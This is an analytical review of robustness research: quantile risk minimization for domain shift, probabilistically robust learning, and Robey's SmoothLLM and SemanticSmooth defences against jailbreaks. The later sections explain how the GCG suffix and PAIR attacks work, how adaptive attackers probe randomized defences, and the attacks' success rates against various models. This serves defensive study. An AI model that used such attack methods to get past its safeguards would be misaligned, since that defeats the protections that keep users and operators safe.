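The N terms are independent noise with variances $\sigma_1^2 = 1$, $\sigma_Y^2 = 2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and only the last varies between domains. A linear predictor $\beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2$ has a mean squared error of

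$$(\beta_1+\beta_2-1)^2\sigma_1^2 + (\beta_2-1)^2\sigma_Y^2 + \beta_2^2\sigma_2^2$$

In a domain where $\sigma_2^2$ is 1, the best weights are 1/3 on $X_1$ and 2/3 on $X_2$, with an error of 0.67. The same weights give an error of 4.67 where $\sigma_2^2$ is 10. The error is equal in every domain only if $\beta_2 = 0$, and it is then lowest at $\beta_1 = 1$, where it equals 2. These weights define the causal predictor, which uses only $X_1$, the cause of Y. EQRM's weights approached them as α approached 1, which made the error more stable across domains but higher in the easy ones.

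Eastwood and colleagues prove a general version for linear models with squared error. The causal predictor must have the same risk in every domain, and the domains must vary enough to rule out any other predictor whose risk is also equal across domains and no higher. Earlier results of this kind required a change to every input variable, but here changes to the variables that Y affects are enough, as long as the other inputs are not too strongly correlated.

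The equal-risk condition is restrictive. If only $\sigma_Y^2$ varied in the example, the predictor with equal risks would be $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, which relies entirely on the effect. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can still find the cause in that case, because it looks for the same function in every domain rather than the same risk. Eastwood and colleagues reply that a user may prefer the equal-risk predictor anyway, because its error stays at $\sigma_2^2$ however noisy Y becomes. This is reasonable if the aim is stable predictions, but EQRM is then not a dependable way to discover causes.

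### Results on cameras and molecules

iWildCam contains photographs of 182 animal species from automatic cameras, with each camera as a domain. Eastwood and colleagues trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48 others. The table shows the losses across the test cameras.

| Training method | Mean | Median | 0.9-quantile | 0.99-quantile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
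| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 6.95 | 7.46 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.66 | 4.50 | 4.98 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

The α = 0.9 version did best at the 0.9-quantile and the α = 0.99 version at the 0.99-quantile, as the theory predicts, but the α = 0.75 version did worse than ERM on the worst camera. With only 48 test cameras, the results in the last two columns depend on one or two cameras.

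EQRM also had a lower mean loss than ERM, which is odd because ERM trains for the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras are harder than the training cameras and so not drawn from the same distribution. Extra training could also explain the result, because every EQRM model started from a finished ERM model. In addition, a classifier can lower its loss on a difficult camera by being less confident, without identifying more animals correctly.

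Eastwood and colleagues propose that researchers report quantiles like these for any algorithm, whatever its training objective. They argue that averages may have hidden the gains the DomainBed study failed to find. IRM's results on iWildCam give this some support, because its mean is worse than ERM's but its 0.9-quantile is better, although its worst camera is much worse. EQRM's advantage on iWildCam also shows in the mean, so it supports the argument less.

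In the second dataset, OGB-MolPCBA, the task is to predict the properties of molecules. Its domains are very small, averaging 3.6 molecules each, and there are 44,930 of them for training and another 43,793 for testing. EQRM with α = 0.99 reduced the worst test risk from ERM's 16.04 to 7.16, but the rest of the distribution changed little. The 0.99-quantile fell from 0.49 to 0.46, and the mean rose from 0.051 to 0.053. The large improvement is therefore limited to the very end of the tail, where a domain may contain only a handful of molecules, too few to estimate its risk reliably.

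The published table for this dataset also contains an error. Its quantiles for IRM and GroupDRO, a method that minimizes the largest training risk, are identical to those in the iWildCam table. They cannot be right, because IRM's lowest listed risk, 0.098, is higher than its listed mean of 0.073. GroupDRO's 0.25-quantile of 0.68 implies a mean of at least 0.51, but its listed mean is 0.21. CORAL's 0.75-quantile of 1.23 is also inconsistent with its listed mean of 0.055. Only the comparison between EQRM and ERM is usable.

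### Results with few domains

Eastwood and colleagues trained on the two ColoredMNIST domains where colour agrees with the class and tested on the one where this relationship is reversed.

| Method | Random start | After ERM pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| GroupDRO | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| IRM | 52.5% | 69.7% |
| V-REx | 55.2% | 71.6% |
| EQRM | 53.4% | 71.4% |

A classifier trained on grey digits, which have no misleading colour, reached 72.1%. GroupDRO's failure shows why the smoothed tail matters. Using colour gives the lowest worst-case risk over the two training domains, so a method that optimizes over only those domains keeps using it.

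EQRM did no better than V-REx, which is unsurprising because the two methods become so similar at high α. With two training domains, the α values used, from 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, act as a heavy penalty on unequal risks rather than as meaningful probabilities. Eastwood and colleagues also used test-domain data to choose every method's settings, so the 71.4% is not comparable with MBDG's 63.5% in the same reversed domain.

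On five DomainBed datasets with four or six domains each, EQRM had an average accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 63.3% for ERM and 64.6% for CORAL. EQRM had the highest score on PACS, 86.5% against 86.2% for CORAL. These differences are small for benchmarks where repeated runs can reverse a ranking, and Eastwood and colleagues warn against judging algorithms by such averages.

### Whether domains are random draws

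The meaning of α depends on the training and test domains being drawn independently from the same distribution. Eastwood and colleagues concede that this is rarely true, since hospitals, for example, share funders and suppliers. They propose changing how developers collect data. A developer could pick 100 US hospitals at random, train on their data with the desired α, and deploy the system in all US hospitals, where it should succeed with probability about α.

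This is a good answer when developers have a complete list to sample from. They could also set aside some randomly chosen hospitals as a check. With 100 of them, if the true share of hospitals below a given risk were 90%, the measured share would have a standard error of about three percentage points. The plan does not protect against new hospitals or later changes in equipment, and labelling data from 100 hospitals would be expensive.

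Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, raise a more basic objection, taken from the statistician Peter Walley. If developers can put a probability on each possible domain, they can average the domains into one overall distribution and are back to assuming that training and test data come from the same source. The objection is strong against average-case training, where only the overall distribution matters, but weaker against QRM, because the quantile depends on how the risk is divided among domains, and averaging discards that information. It is still doubtful whether anyone knows the right distribution over domains.

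### Who chooses α

Singh and colleagues also object that EQRM fixes the level of caution during training. An engineer training a medical classifier, for example, may not know where doctors will use it or how much risk they will accept. Singh and colleagues therefore train one network with an extra input, λ, which the doctor sets at deployment. The network is trained to have low average risk at λ = 0, low risk in the worst domain at λ = 1, and low CVaR in between. They choose each training update to improve the network at some values of λ without making it worse at others.

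Singh and colleagues tested this on a version of ColoredMNIST with ten training domains, most of which had the same link between colour and class. In a test domain with that common link, their method scored 95.8% and EQRM 67.8%. With the link reversed, their method scored 70.3% and EQRM 72.1%. The adjustable network had an advantage in this comparison because its λ was low for the common domain and high for the reversed one, while EQRM had a single setting. A doctor who wrongly expected the common link could lose most of the benefit. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that operators may struggle to state their preferences and that the training takes more computation. Still, letting operators choose at deployment makes sense where they know more about the new domain than the developer did.

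### The same relaxation for small perturbations

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to adversarial training. Their version ignores a small fraction ρ of the disturbances δ to each image and minimizes the highest loss among the rest. When the loss simply counts errors, the objective is

$$\min_h\; \Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_{\delta}\big[h(x+\delta)\ne y\big]>\rho\Big]$$

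An image counts as a failure only if more than a fraction ρ of its disturbances δ cause a wrong answer. The tolerance ρ corresponds to 1 − α, with disturbances in place of domains. But the developer chooses the distribution of δ, for example a uniform one, and can draw as many samples as needed, so there is no equivalent of the shortage of domains that makes α imprecise.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their algorithm beat every baseline by six percentage points on robustness to 99% of disturbances. Robey and colleagues also state that the method needs no more training examples than ERM, while full adversarial training can need arbitrarily many. That claim cannot hold for every class of predictors. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) constructs a class in which some predictor has no failures, yet any learning rule that must choose from the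 class can still have a failure rate above one in eight, however large the training set. *It begins with a boundary* (2023) modifies the objective for problems with two classes, studies when an optimal classifier exists, and connects the approach to CVaR.

Ignoring 1% of disturbances during training is sensible if disturbances arise by chance, as camera noise does, but an attacker can search for the ones that were ignored.

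## From image shifts to jailbreak defences

Robey's dissertation has three parts, on perturbations, distribution shifts and jailbreaks. Each chapter reproduces one paper, and there is no general introduction or conclusion. The abstract describes all of the work as protection against "adversarial exploitation". That description fits perturbations and jailbreaks better than distribution shift, because no adversary causes a shift such as snow in images.

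On a slide for a guest lecture at Penn in February 2024, *Robustness in the age of LLMs*, Robey placed the same subjects on a line from "more synthetic" to "more realistic". Adversarial robustness is at the synthetic end, distribution shift is in the middle, and AI safety, which includes jailbreaking, is at the realistic end. The slide also has a timeline of the field, marked 2012, 2019 and 2023. Robey's own research followed a different order. According to Robey's CV, the first paper on natural shifts (2020) came before the main papers on perturbations (2021 to 2024).

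The lecture slides don't include a claim that the image methods led to the jailbreak defences. The closest thing to an explicit link is in an appendix to *SmoothLLM* (2023), a paper by Robey, Wong and colleagues that proposes a defence for language models. They write there that deep networks often fail after "seemingly innocuous changes" to their input, and they cite all three of the earlier papers on natural shifts. They then turn to adversarial examples, and the defence comes from that literature. Robey also co-wrote the attack papers PAIR and RoboPAIR and the benchmark JailbreakBench.

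### Perturbing the prompt and taking a vote

SmoothLLM began as a response to GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a 2023 attack that adds a suffix of mostly meaningless characters to a harmful request. A program searches for a suffix that makes the model comply. Robey and colleagues found that changing a small percentage of the characters in these suffixes often cut the attack's success rate by more than a factor of ten.

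The defence makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q% of the characters in each. It can replace scattered characters (a swap), replace a consecutive run (a patch) or insert new ones. It perturbs the whole prompt because it doesn't know where a suffix is, or whether there is one. The language model answers every copy, and a function JB marks each response 1 if it is objectionable and 0 if not. The vote is

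$$V = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{JB}(\text{LLM}(Q_j)) > \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $Q_j$ is a perturbed copy and γ is normally 1/2. SmoothLLM returns one of the responses that agree with the vote, so if most copies led to refusals, the user sees a refusal.

The defence therefore needs a judge, a program that recognizes harmful responses. One judge in the experiments searched for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any response without them as a jailbreak. When q was large, the model sometimes replied that the garbled question made no sense, and this judge wrongly counted that as a jailbreak too. A better judge would avoid the mistake, but a developer with a very reliable one could apply it to the ordinary response and skip the copies.

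### The guarantee

Let α be the probability that a single perturbed copy defeats the attack. The copies are independent, and the defence succeeds if s, the number of copies that defeat the attack, is at least half of N:

$$\Pr(\text{defence succeeds}) = \sum_{N/2\,\le\, s\,\le\, N} \binom{N}{s}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-s}\,\alpha^{s}$$

With five copies and α = 0.8, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five copies defeat the attack are 0.2048, 0.4096 and 0.3277, which add up to 0.942. Two copies do better, at 0.96, because a tie counts as a successful defence. But voting helps only if each copy is more likely than not to defeat the attack. At α = 0.4, five copies succeed with probability 0.317, compared with 0.4 for a single copy.

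To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails exactly when k or more of the suffix's characters change. Then α is the chance that a random perturbation changes at least k of them. For swaps, if we ignore the small chance that a new character is the same as the old one,

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\binom{m}{M}}\;\sum_{i\ge k}\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}$$

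Here m is the length of the prompt, $m_S$ the length of the suffix and M the number of characters that SmoothLLM changes. The attacked prompts for the open model Llama2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With q at 10%, SmoothLLM changes 16 characters, about nine of which fall in the suffix. If k is 8, α is about 0.79.

The published formula mistakenly has $\binom{M}{i}$ instead of $\binom{m_S}{i}$, which would make α less than 0.0001 in the same example. With the correct count, the paper's conclusion that a few copies and a modest q are enough still holds for k-unstable suffixes. The assumption that suffixes are k-unstable is the bigger problem, because it describes the attack, which the attacker chooses.

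### Where the method comes from

Robey and colleagues say that randomized smoothing influenced their definition of SmoothLLM. Randomized smoothing is a defence against adversarial examples that replaces a classifier f with a smoothed one:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr_{x'\sim\mathcal{B}(x)}\left[f(x')=c\right]$$

The distribution $\mathcal{B}(x)$ usually adds Gaussian noise to the image x, and g returns the label c that f gives most often. Robey and colleagues point out that SmoothLLM instead changes discrete characters and handles generated text, for which there may be no single correct answer. It also needs at most about twenty copies, compared with hundreds or thousands for images.

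Randomized smoothing guarantees that no disturbance below a certain size can change the prediction, but SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only suffixes that are already fragile.

Neither method needs a model of natural variation, since random noise and random characters can be generated without knowing how inputs vary in practice. SmoothLLM also makes use of sensitivity to input changes, which the image methods try to remove. MBDG trains the classifier to keep its prediction the same under G, whereas SmoothLLM relies on the harmful response disappearing when characters change.

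Eric Wong, SmoothLLM's second author, is an indirect link between the two lines of research. In 2020, Wong and Zico Kolter combined randomized smoothing with a learned model of image changes, and the certification work in Robey's dissertation used their framework to train G. But the SmoothLLM paper cites Wong and Kolter's work only as an example of research on changes in images, so the citation is not evidence that the defence was based on learned models.

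### Results and costs

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna, another open model, and 51% of those to Llama2. SmoothLLM reduced both figures to below 1% when it used swaps and more than six copies. With only two copies and q at 10%, GCG's success rate was 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama2.

A separate test in Robey's dissertation compares SmoothLLM, using ten copies of each prompt, with a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. The attacks tested include PAIR, whose prompts are ordinary sentences. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

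| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 56% | 2% | 57% | 4% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 88% | 4% | 51% | 48% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 39% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 3% | 17% | 40% |

The filter did about as well as SmoothLLM against GCG, and it doesn't need to run the model several times. SmoothLLM did better than the filter against PAIR, but PAIR still succeeded often on Vicuna and GPT-4, probably because a model can understand an ordinary sentence with a few typing errors. The true success rates may be higher than the table shows, because the judge, Llama Guard, missed 47% of jailbreaks in a comparison with human labels. Robey and his coauthors chose it because it rarely flagged harmless responses.

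The size of the benefit also varies between experiments. The SmoothLLM paper reports a 29-fold reduction in PAIR's success on GPT-3.5, while the table shows a fivefold reduction. In Nathi Magubane's article *AI Can Write a Wedding Toast or Summarize a Paper* (2023), Robey says that the success rate of suffix attacks fell below 1% on every model considered. The rate on Vicuna was 5% in the later test, which used different requests and a different judge.

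Robey also says in the article that changing ten characters in a 200-character prompt (a q of 5%) doesn't alter its meaning for a person. Such changes affected the models more than they would a person. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, using twenty copies at this setting lowered Llama2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. The defence also multiplies the number of model runs by N.

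Robey and colleagues propose a variant to recover the lost accuracy. It answers the original prompt unless every perturbed copy produces a jailbreak. They report that it restores normal performance on an instruction-following test with similar robustness. As described, though, this rule would let most attacks through, because the model answers the original attack if the perturbations defeat it on even one copy. The reported robustness presumably depends on a step missing from the description.

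They also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker designs prompts to defeat the defence. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM doesn't provide, so they attacked a substitute that perturbs tokens (the word fragments a model reads) instead of characters. The resulting suffixes were no more successful against SmoothLLM than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is limited evidence that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks, because the substitute differs from the real defence and some attacks search without gradients.

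### Rewriting instead of scrambling

The SmoothLLM paper suggests paraphrasing as an alternative to changing characters. Ji, Hou, Robey and colleagues developed this idea in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024). Like SmoothLLM, their defence, SemanticSmooth, combines the responses to several altered copies of a prompt, but it uses transformations meant to preserve the prompt's meaning. A small network learns which transformation to use for a given prompt.

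This resembles the 2020 method more closely. A paraphrase changes the wording of a request but should not change whether the model should answer it, just as G changes the weather in a picture but not the traffic sign. The closest match is a G that developers specify, such as rotation, because developers also choose the kinds of rewriting in advance instead of learning them from examples of two domains. This comparison is an inference from the two designs, and Robey's dissertation doesn't make it.

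Ji and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth on three language models, three attacks and two instruction-following datasets. They report that it had the best trade-off between robustness and normal performance among the defences they compared. They also found that the transformations help explain how GCG's apparently meaningless suffixes work. Like SmoothLLM, SemanticSmooth has to process several versions of each prompt, and rewriting adds a further step.

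### A weaker assumption about attacks

The k-unstable assumption implies that an attack's success rate drops to zero once enough characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this with GCG and PAIR on versions of Llama2 and Vicuna with seven billion parameters. The success rate fell gradually and did not drop abruptly to zero. They therefore propose a weaker condition, (k, ε)-instability:

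$$\Pr\left[\text{JB}(\text{LLM}(Q))=1 \;\middle|\; d_H(S,S')\ge k\right]\le\epsilon$$

S is the original suffix, S′ is its perturbed version in the copy Q, and $d_H$ is the number of characters that differ. When at least k characters change, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. Quantile risk minimization similarly allows a small share of failures. The new lower bound on α is (1 − ε) times the sum given earlier, with the correct $\binom{m_S}{i}$.

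For GCG on Llama2 with swaps, Kumarappan and Mehrotra fit the success rate as

$$\text{ASR}(k) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

Six is the smallest whole number of changes that brings this below 5%. They then take a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix and set q to 10%, which gives an α of at least 0.93. They suggest ten copies for a 95% chance of a successful defence, but by their formula two copies give more than 99%.

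That figure is probably too optimistic, because the fitted curve averages over many prompts while the guarantee applies to a single prompt. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive almost any change and the rest never do. The average success rate would be 5%, but extra copies would not stop the robust suffixes, which an attacker would look for. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the perturbed copies, and they acknowledge that their curves may not apply to other attacks or models. Their condition is more realistic than the original, but it still requires a reliable value of ε for the particular attack.

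### Why an attacker is not like the weather

Quantile risk minimization assumes that domains are drawn at random, independently of the classifier. This fits hospital images, because hospitals don't choose their stains to confuse a classifier. But a jailbreak attacker can keep trying prompts until one works, so a low average failure rate gives much less protection.

SmoothLLM has one advantage here: it chooses its random changes after the attacker has sent the prompt. The attacker can't prepare for a particular set of changes, but can look for prompts that still work after most of them. Robey and colleagues expected this and called for research on "robust attacks" that can't be stopped by randomized defences that need little compute.

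Researchers also lack an agreed set of changes to text that preserve its label. A small change in brightness rarely turns one traffic sign into another, but changing one letter can turn "now" into "not". A paraphrase may drop a detail that makes a request harmless or dangerous. People can also disagree about the label itself. When three experts judged 100 pairs of prompts and responses for Robey's dissertation, they agreed 95% of the time, and the best automatic judge matched their majority view on 88% of the pairs.

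The methods also act at different stages. The image methods change a classifier's weights during training, while SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth leave the language model's weights unchanged and do extra computation on every prompt. Robey and colleagues chose this approach because they considered retraining large models too expensive and because outsiders can only send queries to closed ones. Neither defence trains a language model to make the same decision about a request and its paraphrases, which would be a closer counterpart to MBDG.

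In September 2024 Robey became a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and a consultant for Gray Swan AI. Robey's CV gives May 2026 as the end date for both positions and lists no later post. In February 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported Robey's view, quoted on Robey's homepage, that developers should wrap language models in several systems with "different but overlapping defenses". The results above partly support this, since the perplexity filter blocked most GCG prompts with little drawback and SmoothLLM blocked more PAIR prompts than the filter did. But defences that work on different attacks can still share a weakness, and an attacker who knows about all of them can search for a prompt that gets past every one.
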